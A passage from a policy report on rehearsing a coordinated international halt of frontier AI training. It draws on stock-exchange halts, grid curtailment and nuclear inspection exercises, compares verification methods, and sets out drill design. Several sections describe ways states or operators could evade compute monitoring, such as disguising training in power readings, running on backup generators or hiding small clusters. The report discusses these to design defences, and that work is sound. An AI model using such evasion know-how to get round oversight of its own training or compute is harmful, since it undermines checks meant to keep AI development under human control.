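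A real halt costs far more than an hour-long drill. Thirty days of idle chips would cost $180 million for this one run, unless the operator could use them for inference. A drill can show that the halt procedure works, but it provides very little evidence of whether a company would accept losses of that size or try to avoid them.

### Stock exchanges that practise stopping

Private operators in other industries already stop on command, and some have to test that they can. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the markets reopened each time.

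The exchanges' rules require designated trading firms to join at least one industry-wide test every year. Each firm then attests that it could process the messages that start and end a halt, or reports which ones it could not. After a real halt, the exchanges must review what happened and report to their regulator within six months. A programme for halting AI training could borrow most of this. Compute providers could sign a similar statement once a year. It would be worth including the restart message in that statement too, because a provider that doubts it will be allowed to resume has more reason to resist stopping.

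China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, with limits of 5 and 7 per cent. It closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought the rule had made the panic worse, because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. AI developers given several hours' notice of a halt might likewise rush to finish a run or copy a checkpoint abroad. An exercise could give notice to one company and none to another, then compare what their engineers did, though people in a drill have less reason to rush.

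Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares automatic AI shutdowns with market halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, and argues that developers could install them now with little political difficulty. That may be true for accidents inside one company that a quick stop can end, but it is much less convincing for a coordinated halt. One national regulator oversees the US stock exchanges, crossing a published threshold triggers a halt, and anyone can see that trading has stopped. A coordinated halt of AI training would depend on a disputed judgement, involve companies in rival states and last for weeks, mostly out of public view.

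### Power companies that can cut off a data centre

Electricity suppliers can cut power to a data centre from outside. Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers sites that demand 75 megawatts or more. For those that connect after 2025, utilities must have equipment or procedures to cut their power when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to shed demand to prevent a wider blackout. In an emergency, ERCOT can also have large sites told to use their backup generators or reduce their demand.

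ERCOT's older Emergency Response Service is a better model for testing. It pays electricity users who agree to reduce demand within 10 or 30 minutes of an instruction, and ERCOT can test them without warning. AI clusters can do something similar on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut a 256-chip cluster's power use by a quarter for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs.

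But a grid operator only wants a site to draw less power from the grid, whether or not its computers keep working. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, and the Texas law treats switching to generators as an acceptable response. If a government cut a site's grid supply to enforce a halt, the utility's meter could drop to zero while the training run continued on diesel. If officials disabled the generators too, they would also stop inference and cooling, and the run would lose any progress since its last checkpoint. Cutting the power is therefore a fallback for when an operator refuses to stop, and organisers who rehearse it should measure electricity at the chips as well as at the utility's meter.

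## Can states confirm that the others have stopped?

A halt on training is harder to verify than a full shutdown, which inspectors inside a data centre can easily confirm. Because inference continues during a halt, the building still draws power and gives off heat, so inspectors have to work out what its chips are calculating. They also have to account for undeclared data centres. With today's methods, states that admitted each other's inspectors could probably catch a large breach at a known site, but they could not prove that a country has no hidden site.

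*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into watching chips at monitored sites, making sure newly made chips go to those sites, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. New chips matter less in a halt of a few weeks, because a large cluster usually takes months to install.

### Checking the sites on the list

Each state would first declare its data centres, the chips in them and their owners. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that states could set up such a registry within a year. Inspectors would pick a random sample of chips from the list and check that chips with those serial numbers were on site. Cameras would then show whether any chips were removed. The declaration would help even a rival that distrusts it, because a chip found outside its declared location would be a breach, whatever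 it was used for.

Even honest declarations would contain mistakes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Barnett points out that a state may also refuse to list chips on its military bases, and that even an honest state has to convince its rivals that it has hidden none there.

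Power readings can give some idea of what listed chips are doing, because a site's power use rises and falls about once a second during a large training run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so that rate would produce about three false alarms per site per day. Combining evidence over a whole day cut the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1 per cent.

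Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of those runs within a day. In small trials, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model. Inspectors would have to bring their own meters, because the method needs at least two readings a second and an ordinary billing meter records far fewer.

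These results come entirely from simulated data centres. The detector responds to the rhythm of training, so other machinery with a similar cycle also sets it off. It would probably miss the inference part of reinforcement learning.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested monitoring on one real chip. A sensor around the chip's power cable recorded permitted work, and software then raised an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling that recording. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a way to pool them.

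The recording is the weak point because if the operator can slip forbidden work into it, the monitor may later miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the chips closely during the recording, which means seeing some of the operator's code.

Records of computation could show what a site did last week. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the checking side store a timestamped hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched that traffic. The checking side could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare results. Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat it, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is one to five years away. An operator could still hide some work,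 because chips often redo calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25, and the operator could hide other work in the difference.

Physical inspection has no such technical hurdles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. Inspectors can also check cables more easily than code, which would help verify the fixed sets of chips that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Scher and Thiergart suggest sets of, for example, 128 chips, and think slightly modified network equipment could limit the connections between sets without stopping text inference.

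### Finding the sites that are not on it

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A large constant load also stands out in electricity records, but it could come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A state that is trying to hide a data centre may be able to conceal one with more than 10,000 chips.

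Sites near the limit of detection could still do a lot of training during a halt. At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. In the same time, 1,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and satellites would probably not recognise a site that small.

People may notice breaches that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, with guaranteed asylum, and interviews with AI staff on neutral ground. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering among 28 possible ways to check limits on research. But a tip can be mistaken or planted, and a government that learns of a breach from a spy may be unable to show its evidence. A month is also a short time for an engineer to notice something odd, decide to report it and find a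 safe way to do so.

| Method | Ready now? | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Yes, with access | Whether the listed chips are where the state says | Everything left off the list |
| Confirming that a site is switched off | Yes | That nothing is running there | Other sites |
| Power readings during inference | Partly: tested on one chip and in simulation | Signs of training at a known site | Some disguised runs |
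| On-site inspectors | Yes, with access | Extra chips, altered cables, staff who can't explain a job | What happens between visits |
| Detailed records of computation | Operators can keep them now, but trusted checking is years away | What a site did in the past | Undeclared sites |
| Satellites and electricity records | Yes, for large sites | Big undeclared data centres | Small or well-hidden ones |
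| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Yes | Hidden projects and intentions | Secrets that few people know |
| Secure processors beside or inside chips | No: Scher and Thiergart estimated two to five years in 2024 | What a chip is doing, without an inspector present | Chips that lack them |

A halt in the next year or two would therefore depend heavily on physical access, which is more a political problem than a technical one. If states can't agree on any way to monitor running chips, Barnett's last resort is to power them off and let rival inspectors confirm it. Powering off the chips would also end the inference that makes a halt affordable.

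### How soon must a breach come to light?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a long pause between two rival countries. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in under six months. The leader would then have less time to respond to cheating, and deterring it would require more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to the countries.

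Gan's numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and come partly from an imagined scenario. Such a clock would barely move in a 30-day halt. Finding a breach after a week or two may be soon enough if states mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, but a week could be far too late if they called the halt because the training itself might be dangerous. Organisers should decide which of these fears the drill addresses before they decide how quickly a breach must be found.

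### The odds of visiting the right building

Suppose a state declares N sites, d of them are in breach, and inspectors visit k sites chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one site in breach is

1 − C(N−d, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible choices that miss every breach. For a state with 50 sites:

| Sites in breach | Chance with 10 visits | Chance with 25 visits |
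|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 69% | 97% |

A single breach is hard to find this way. Inspectors would have to visit 45 of the 50 sites for a 90 per cent chance of reaching the one in breach. One round of ten visits gives a 20 per cent chance, and four weekly rounds, each with a fresh draw, raise it to 59 per cent if the breach stays in one place.

Inspectors must also recognise the breach when they get there. If they do so 70 per cent of the time, the 20 per cent chance falls to 14 per cent. Trusted power meters at every listed site would improve the odds more than extra visits because they would monitor all the sites at once, so the main difficulty would be recognising a breach. The formula doesn't cover undeclared sites, since inspectors can't select a site that isn't on the list.

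### Five weeks in Jordan

Arms inspectors have rehearsed a search of this kind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let a state that suspects a secret nuclear explosion request an inspection. The treaty has never entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO, practises these inspections. It held an exercise in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014 (CTBTO, *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)*). Mackby, who was a technical observer, described the exercise in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015).

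In the scenario, the fictional state of Alluvia accused its neighbour, Maridia, of a secret test. Forty inspectors had to search 1,000 square kilometres. Senior experts from seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, wrote the scenario, and only the control team knew it in advance. The organisers set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals, and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them.

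The people playing Maridia made the inspectors' work difficult. They blamed the signals on an earthquake and a medical isotope plant, closed off an area on security grounds and delayed the drilling machines for several days. When a broken cap came off a pipe in an inspector's hand, they threatened to bar him from the site. The inspectors marked 29 areas of interest, narrowed them to two and found the gases in one. They did not rule on Maridia's guilt, because the treaty leaves that to its member states.

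Mackby reports that experts praised the exercise but noticed that some inspectors missed obvious signs and that the team took too few samples and underestimated travel times. A camera and some radiation detectors also failed. In CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, the head of the evaluation team called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and an improvement on the previous one, in Kazakhstan in 2008. The later exercise cost about $20 million, and the European Union and ten countries contributed half of that.

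The exercise in Jordan is a useful precedent for AI because China and the United States both took part, though neither had ratified the treaty. Countries can evidently practise inspections together before they agree to be subject to them.

The treaty's timetable is a worse model because it is too slow. The organisation's council has 96 hours to approve an inspection, and the inspectors then have six days to arrive. In those ten days, a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed could perform more than three times 10^25 FLOP. A short halt would need inspectors or meters in place from the start.

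### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

AI inspectors would work close to sensitive material, including model weights, customers' data and possibly military projects. Nuclear specialists face a stricter version of this problem when they try to confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead, because inspectors must not learn how the weapon works.

Britain and Norway tried one solution in a joint exercise in Norway in 2009. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain sent the inspectors. The inspectors tracked a mock weapon as it was dismantled, using seals and radiation measurements, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The detector's readings went to an information barrier, a closed set of electronics that analyses the measurement and shows only a red or green light. The inspectors could learn whether an object passed the agreed test without seeing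 the data.

The host may fear that such a box leaks secrets, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it. One remedy is to build several identical boxes, use one chosen at random and let the inspectors take another apart.

France and Germany ran a different kind of exercise in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and again in 2022. It was part of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of more than 25 countries. The inspectors could not watch the mock dismantlement, so they searched the room beforehand, monitored what went in and out, sealed the containers and searched the room again afterwards. The aim was to account for all the nuclear material without seeing anybody handle it.

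An American test in 1967 showed why such arrangements are necessary. The organisers mixed fake weapons with real ones. Inspectors were better at telling them apart when they had more access, but more access also exposed classified information.

Some of these methods could work in data centres. The monitor that Kimpson tested could sit in a sealed box that displays only "alarm" or "no alarm", and inspectors could search a server hall before and after sensitive work without watching the work. But all these exercises began with a declared object, so while they are evidence that inspectors can track an object without seeing inside it, they provide little evidence about whether inspectors could find a hidden one.

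### A drill with planted breaches

A verification drill for AI could combine the secrecy of the Jordan exercise with far more events. The following design has not been tried. Two states would each declare a set of sites and announce a mock pause at them, with a limit on training low enough that small, harmless runs would break it. The exercise control team would then stage violations with the help of a few people at each site. Neither the inspectors nor the staff who escort them should know where the violations are.

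| Seeded violation | What ought to find it | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A rack of chips missing from the declaration | A count by inspectors | The sample was too small or the count careless |
| A small training run hidden among inference jobs | Power readings | A poor baseline or too many ignored alarms |
| Several hours missing from a site's records | Comparing the records with the power readings | Nobody puts the two together |
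| A container of chips at an undeclared address | Satellites, electricity records or a tip | A limit of present methods, perhaps not a mistake |
| A report from a staff member to the whistleblower line | The office that receives it | The report got lost or nobody believed it |

In a real halt, a false accusation could end the agreement as surely as a missed breach. Some sites in the exercise should therefore have suspicious features, such as a cooling plant that looks too large, but no breach, and some rounds should contain no violations. Otherwise, inspectors will learn to expect a violation in every round, and a team that accuses everybody will score well.

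Exercise control must also guard against someone passing off a real breach as part of the drill. Before the drill starts, it should list every seeded violation and give both governments a hash of the list. When it reveals the list afterwards, both can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it. Anything suspicious that isn't on the list needs a real explanation.

Exercise control should include disguised violations in its drills and change them from one drill to the next. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor with a spoiled baseline caught nearly all openly run training but missed all disguised training. That monitor would have passed a drill that used only obvious violations.

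After the inspection, officials from both states should receive the inspectors' findings and decide whether a breach has occurred. Inspectors in Jordan left that judgement to governments, and a halt agreement would probably do the same. A government might reject clear evidence or demand more time, and better sensors would not prevent that.

### What ten out of ten would prove

Inspectors who find all ten seeded violations in a drill might still miss a quarter of real ones. If their true miss rate is m, they will find ten out of ten with probability (1 − m)^10, which falls to 5 per cent when m is about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the drill therefore rules out only miss rates above about 26 per cent.

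| Seeded violations, all found | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the inspectors find nine out of ten, the limit rises to about 39 per cent. The exercise in Jordan had one staged nuclear test, which the inspectors found. By this measure, a single result is almost no evidence of how often they would succeed. The exercise was still valuable because it produced a list of faults, and a first AI drill would probably be valuable for the same reason.

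The calculation assumes that the violations are independent and resemble real ones. Repeating the same trick ten times at one site is closer to one test than to ten. Kimpson's 188 detections out of 188 would imply a miss rate below 2 per cent, but all 188 cases involved the same kind of disguise and the same chip. Results from several drills can be combined if the methods stay roughly the same, so 30 violations could come from three drills of ten. If organisers overhaul the inspection after each drill, as they should when it fails, the earlier successes count for less.

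The people who stage a seeded violation also have a limited budget and little personal stake in hiding it. A government that had decided to cheat would spend money on concealment and might pressure its staff to lie, so the true miss rate against a determined state is probably higher than the rate measured in any drill.

### Would a drill teach cheats where to hide?

A state that takes part in a verification drill learns how the inspectors work, including which rooms they ask to see, how long they take to arrive and what they overlook. If exercise control then reports that the inspectors missed a container of chips at an undeclared address, a state that later decides to violate the halt will know what to try.

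Organisers could keep the detailed findings secret. Both governments would receive the overall detection rate, while only a small verification staff would learn which violations went unnoticed and why. This would keep the details from outsiders, but the most worrying potential violator is one of the two states. Its own people helped to stage the violations on its territory, so they already know which ones the inspectors missed. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because checks deter states only if they know something about how well the checks work.

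Varying the methods is a better answer. Inspectors can change which chips they sample, which records they request and when they arrive, and intelligence agencies can keep their own sources out of the drill. Random selection works even if a violator knows the method, because when inspectors pick ten of 50 sites at random, each site still has a 20 per cent chance of a visit.

Much of the technical knowledge is already public. Kimpson has released the recordings from his chip, and a state with its own data centres can test ways of disguising training against a power meter at any time. A drill mainly reveals organisational weaknesses, such as a slow visa office or a team that never checks the generators, and organisers can usually fix those before the next drill.

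The objection is harder to answer when nobody can fix the gap. If drills repeatedly show that inspectors can't find sites with 1,000 chips, surprise visits won't solve the problem, and both governments will know it. They could then require smaller sites to be declared, accept the risk or decide that the halt isn't worth having. Without the drills, the gap would still exist, but a government might not know about it, while a rival that had experimented privately would know.

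## Who has to take part, and who should run the exercise?

The smallest useful exercise would involve the United States, China and the companies that run their largest data centres. The two countries hold roughly four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Other states matter mainly because a developer that has to stop training at home could continue in their data centres, and because a few of them control the supply of chips. Only the US and Chinese governments could start organising the exercise soon, though neither would trust the other to referee it.

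### Where the computing power is

Press accounts, such as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, often put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. The American and Chinese figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the large clusters that researchers could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in such data are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.

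Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer count based on customs records and production data, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap seems to be widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces the data, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

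China's share depends on what one counts. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of the computing power in China. It also leaves out chips rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese developers can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s this year, including 1 million in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If so, more than a fifth of their computing power is in buildings that a Chinese order can't reach directly. All these estimates are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached 2.8 million by two separate methods, but claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

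Organisers should redo the list before every exercise. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a country that hosts very little today could matter within two years.

### How much each group adds

The running shares below are approximate because they combine Epoch AI's chip data with an EU figure from a bank publication, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

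| Group | What it adds | Running share of AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Most leading developers and the largest data centres | About 82% |
| European Union | Regulators with legal powers over models on sale | Up to 87% |
| Other hosts, such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan and Britain | Control over places where a stopped run could restart | The rest, if all of them joined |
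| States that control chip supply | A hold on future chips | Almost no change |

The 18 per cent of hardware outside the United States and China would come to about 3.6 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, enough for 36 clusters of 100,000. Most of those 3.6 million are probably not used for the large training runs that a halt would cover. Nobody publishes each country's share of those runs, but the United States and China probably account for more than 82 per cent, because most leading developers are there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only these two countries stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. If so, a 30-day halt hardly needs other countries to take part.

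Countries that host data centres need to take part if training runs can move between countries. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about eight days at 40 per cent of top speed. China could order ByteDance to stop the run, and Malaysia could order the data centre's operator to do so. A drill should include a case like this, because each government may assume that the other has already acted.

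Chip suppliers need not take part in a drill of a short halt, but they would be essential to a drill of a long halt or of the plan that works through chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's participation poses a diplomatic problem because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would not meet with its government as an equal. The World Trade Organization got around this by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory, and an exercise could do so by inviting TSMC as a company.

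AI computing power is at least as concentrated by company as by country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI, so a drill with these five American compute providers could reach nearly as many chips as a drill with the whole United States. The list of frontier developers is different, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power for their frontier work at the end of 2025.

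OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, sometimes from competitors. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Stopping an Anthropic run there could depend on staff who work for a rival, so organisers should invite both the customer and the provider from at least one such contract.

### Who sits in each chair

Each participant should be the person who would decide at three in the morning.

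| Participant | Role in the drill | Who must attend | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government's office | Decides whether to join the halt | The leader, or whoever may act in the leader's absence | Appearing to endorse a halt |
| Ministry or regulator | Signs and delivers the order | The official whose signature the law requires | Showing that it lacks the power |
| Court | Hears the company's challenge | A retired judge | Prejudging a real case |
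| Compute provider | Identifies and stops jobs | The manager who can cut off a customer | Exposing customers and site layouts |
| AI developer | Saves and stops its runs | The executive who controls the largest run, with a lawyer | Losing trade secrets |
| State hosting foreign runs | Orders local operators to stop | The official with authority over data centres | Scaring off investors |
| State supplying chips | Holds back shipments | The head of export licensing | Losing trade and angering a large customer |

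It is better to leave a seat empty than to fill it with a stand-in who lacks the real official's authority, because the stand-in will either agree to things the official would refuse or keep saying that they need to ask. Ministers rarely have a day to spare, so organisers could book them for just the half hour when the decision is made. Participants who need permission should phone for it during the exercise, with the clock still running, because they would have to make the same call in a real halt.

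Some of the people who should take part will not attend. *A multi-country One Health foodborne outbreak simulation exercise* describes an exercise in which two of 11 countries could not bring together people from every relevant sector, even though preventing food poisoning is uncontroversial. A halt exercise would need busier people for a more divisive cause. If nobody comes from the energy ministry, the organisers should record the absence and not let a facilitator improvise the ministry's answers.

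The fears in the table require different protections. Governments can run the legal part at home and share only the results, such as when they issued the order and which sites it covered, so that American officials, for example, don't have to search for a legal power in front of Chinese colleagues. Companies can show their job lists to a few cleared members of exercise control and use code names in the room. Rival companies that discuss with each other when to stop work may face a competition complaint, so they should answer to exercise control separately, with a government lawyer present.

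Companies will also ask whether a regulator can punish them for a fault that the drill exposes. Without some protection, they will send staff who know very little. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own accidental rule-breaking to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. A halt exercise could similarly protect companies from penalties for faults that they fix by an agreed date.

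### Choosing an organiser

| Organiser | Access to data centres | Trust on both sides | Speed of creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments alone | Good, since each can press its own companies | Equal control, but no neutral referee | Months |
| Network of national AI institutes | Only if companies consent | Low in Beijing, which isn't a member | It already exists |
| UN body | Only if the host invites it | Probably acceptable to Beijing, unwelcome in Washington | A year or more |
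| New technical body under a treaty | Strong, if the treaty grants it | Potentially the highest | Many years |

The network of AI institutes has the most relevant scientists. The Korea Times lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore among the network's members and says Britain now manages it. The United States helped found it. The network could write technical problems or supply evaluators, but it can't organise a joint drill because China is not a member.

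The UN has run demanding exercises before. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* describes one in Berlin in September 2022, in which 19 experts from 16 countries spent ten days investigating an invented outbreak of plague. The UN's disarmament office chose the experts and Germany hosted. It was only the second such exercise, held eight years after the first and two years after the tabletop exercise used to plan it. It did not require any company to open its server halls. The American government would also probably object to UN control, since Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported.

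A treaty body would be the natural choice to run the exercise once a treaty exists, but waiting for one could take a very long time. The nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its organisation held its first large field exercise in 2008.

That leaves the two governments. They could form a control team with equal numbers from each side and ask a third country to provide the venue, hold the sealed script and keep the official times. Singapore is one candidate, because it belongs to the network and works closely with both powers. Each government would still control access to its own sites and could cancel whenever relations soured, as they have before. This proposal is a judgement based on the table above, and the arrangement has no precedent in AI.

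A private group could organise an unofficial tabletop sooner. Nicolas Miailhe, who wrote the Korea Times article, co-founded AI Safety Connect, which runs "Track 1.5" meetings, where officials and outside experts talk informally. Such a meeting would be an inexpensive way to find bad questions in a script. But officials who attend informally can't commit their governments, so the exercise would reveal little about what those governments would decide.

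### When somebody important stays away

The American government will clearly be hard to recruit. If it refuses to rehearse a halt, former officials can play its part, as they have in many AI games, and a state or a congressional committee can test some legal questions. Some lawmakers might want to take part. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari urging Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". But members of Congress can't sign a halt order, and retired officials don't know what this president would do. Any account of such an exercise should state prominently that the current administration did not take part.

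Organisers shouldn't give a halt exercise a milder name to persuade a reluctant government to attend. Somebody would eventually leak the script, and officials would then suspect every later invitation.

One team in a tabletop exercise could play a country outside the group that has 50,000 spare chips and offers them to developers during the halt. The other players could offer it something, threaten its chip supply or ignore it. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every state, through benefits such as access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. That may work over years, but sanctions would have barely begun to hurt by the end of a 30-day halt, so the exercise should test what the players can do in the first week.

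Developers of openly released models are easier to include than they may seem, because until release they train on large clusters like other developers, and they have an address and usually a compute provider. But a company that has to stop halfway could post its latest checkpoint online, and somebody in another country could continue the run. An order that mentions only training might not forbid posting the checkpoint. A drill should therefore include a website that hosts model weights and one developer of open models, preferably Chinese because several of China's leading models are open. Once a model is public, thousands of people can adapt it on a few chips. Those runs fall below the halt's limit, and no exercise could invite everyone who has a copy.

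### Joining the test without joining a halt

A government can check that its telephone works without promising to obey the caller. War on the Rocks (2026) places the American and Chinese incident channel among confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate without limiting what they build. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was one. It did not restrict any weapon, and American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A successor channel took on cyber incidents in 2013. Opponents of a halt may notice that such channels tend to acquire new purposes, so the terms of a test should be explicit. One page would be enough:

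- Taking part expresses no view on whether a halt is wise.
- The test creates no duty to obey a real halt order, or to answer one.
- Each government chooses whether to receive only a plain request for a reply or also a mock halt order.
- Nobody publishes a government's results without its consent.
- A government can leave at any time by sending one message.

The third term involves a trade-off. A plain request avoids the word "halt", which makes it easier for a sceptical government to accept, but it can't show whether staff would understand a halt order. Organisers could start everyone on the plain request and offer the mock halt order to those who want it.

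Voluntary arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. A government might also join for the publicity and never staff its desk, though an unannounced test would soon reveal that.

For states that don't take part, a public statement that message tests happen is enough warning of those tests. A full-scale exercise needs more warning, because if several large data centres suddenly cut their power use, a foreign intelligence service might suspect a cyberattack or think that the government was clearing its computers for military work. The Vienna Document requires at least 42 days' notice of large military exercises, and a 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. An AI exercise could copy both, with a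 written notice to all governments six weeks ahead and a reminder the day before. The notice would give the dates, the countries involved and a phone number, but not the script. Financial regulators should get a copy if a listed company is taking part.

### Language, clocks and unfamiliar systems

In April 2024, disaster-medicine experts from the United States, Canada and France ran a tabletop exercise for the emergency services of Toulouse. Hata and colleagues describe the team's review of its own work, which found that real-time translation, detailed scenario design and early contact between planners went well. But language barriers persisted despite the translation, coordinating across time zones was difficult, and some facilitators did not know the French response system. The facilitators also had no way to communicate with each other during the exercise, and nobody had introduced people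 properly beforehand. This is one exercise, judged by the people who ran it, but these problems are ordinary and likely to recur.

A facilitator's ignorance of the host's system could be a bigger problem in a halt drill. An American facilitator might expect the Chinese team to cite a law, and mark the team down when an official phones the company instead. A Chinese facilitator might mistake American lawyers' search for someone who can sign for stalling. Each visiting facilitator should work with a local partner and watch the host's domestic legal drill first.

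The UN exercise in Berlin required its experts to be proficient in English and gave them interpreters for interviews with people who weren't. Requiring English in a halt drill would exclude some of the Chinese officials who would act in a real halt. Those officials should work in Chinese, with interpreters who have learned the technical terms and rehearsed with the script. In the 11-country exercise, four countries translated the documents and one changed the scenario considerably to match its own system. Local changes make a drill more realistic, but every country needs the same limit, start time and wording of the order, or the results won't be comparable.

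Time zones make a live session awkward. In winter, 9 a.m. in Beijing is 5 p.m. the previous day in San Francisco and 8 p.m. in Washington, so a two-hour meeting is tolerable for those three cities, but it would start at 2 a.m. in Brussels. A longer tabletop could run over several days, with each team making its moves during its own working hours. That would put less pressure on the teams, so the organisers should keep at least one decision that requires waking people at night.

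Organisers also try to test too much at once. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of cross-border training, describes an Irish exercise whose evaluators warned against planning too ambitiously and found that agencies easily became confused about their roles. A first halt exercise could involve two governments, one compute provider and one developer from each country, and a single order. The next exercise could add Malaysia and a training run that has moved.

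## How can a realistic scenario be written when the danger is disputed?

A scenario writer can leave the danger out, let each government supply its own, borrow one from a real event or make the dispute part of the test. A programme should probably start by leaving the danger out, because governments that disagree about AI can still practise the same procedure. But this kind of drill can't show whether leaders would order a halt, and disagreement over the danger may cause most of the delay in a real crisis.

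Writers of nuclear exercises rarely have to deal with a disputed danger, because players agree that melting fuel is dangerous, even if they may argue over whether to evacuate a town. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, about 6.5 per cent of full power at first and 1.5 per cent an hour later, so engineers can calculate how soon the water would boil away if the pumps failed. American plants declare an emergency at one of four levels, using criteria agreed in advance, many of them instrument readings.

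### What the experts disagree about

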